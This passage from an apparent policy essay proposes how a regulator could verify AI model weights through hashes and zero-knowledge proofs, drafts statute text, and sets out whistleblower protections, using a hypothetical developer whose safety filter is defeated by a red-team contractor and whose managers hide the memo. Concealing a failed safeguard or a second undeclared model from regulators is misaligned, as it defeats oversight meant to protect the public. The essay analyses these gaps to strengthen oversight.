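Fernhill can use a cryptographic commitment to show that a model has not changed since a test. It gives the Office a hash of the weights file on the day of the test, and officials can later check the file against that hash. Officials can learn nothing useful about the weights from the hash, but they also cannot use it to tell how the model behaves. Even a harmless fix changes the hash completely, so Fernhill would have to report each new version and explain what it had changed.

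A hash alone does not prove that customers are using the tested model. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular answer came from the hashed weights without disclosing them. Producing such a proof for a very large model takes far more computation than running the model, so for now these proofs are better suited to occasional checks than to every answer.

The methods work best together. Officials could hash the model's weights themselves at Fernhill's premises, load them onto secure hardware, run the bioweapons test, and check the hash again on the day of release. They would also need to include the filter, because it may be a separate program, and testing the weights alone would then miss the fault described in the memo.

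> The Office may examine model weights only on equipment at the developer's premises or in a facility that both have agreed to secure, and may not keep a copy. The developer must give the Office a hash of each model the Office tests and of the safeguards used with that model. The developer may not record the Office's questions.

All of these methods apply only to a model the company has declared, so they can't show that Fernhill has no second model on other servers. Officials would be more likely to learn of a second model from an employee, or from records of how much computing power the company uses.

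### Remedies that count equity

Gitau and colleagues write that courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts as pay, and they cite a recent ruling, *Shah v. Skillz*, that stock options are not "wages". They also point out that a $600,000 award would be negligible for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

Putting the word "equity" into the statute would settle whether she can recover it, but not how much it is worth. A private company's shares may have no market price, and a court would have to guess what they would have fetched. It is simpler to let the shares keep vesting:

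> A person who suffers retaliation may recover twice the pay they lost, including equity. If there is reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred, their equity continues to vest and they may return to work until the case ends.

Federal mine safety law sets a precedent for granting this kind of relief before a case ends. The company risks paying someone for months and then winning the case. A poor performer might even file a report to delay an expected dismissal. But Fernhill could end the temporary relief early by showing that it had decided to dismiss the employee before she reported, which gives honest managers a reason to document their decisions.

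### The three items under the statute

| | What an insider may send | What the Office may demand | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | The memo and the log entries that support it | The memo, the full log and sworn answers from its authors | That the filter failed, but not the questions that defeat it |
| Bioweapons score | The score and the test method | Every related test, and a repeat of the test | The score, unless publishing it creates a security risk |
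| Weights | Their hash and location | Tests where the weights are | Nothing |

Under such a statute, Fernhill's salaried safety tester could send the memo and the relevant log entries through the Office's inbox even if she suspected no violation of law. Fernhill couldn't sue her over the trade secret, the NDA or the copying. The contractor who attacked the filter could do the same with the same protection.

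The Office's scientists repeat the questions and confirm that the filter fails. They then demand the remaining records. These show that Fernhill's managers received the memo five weeks earlier and reported nothing, so the company has lost its protection from a fine. Officials then test the unreleased model at Fernhill's premises and reproduce the bioweapons score. The statute lets the Office order a repair or delay a release based on these findings, without first proving that Fernhill lied to anyone.
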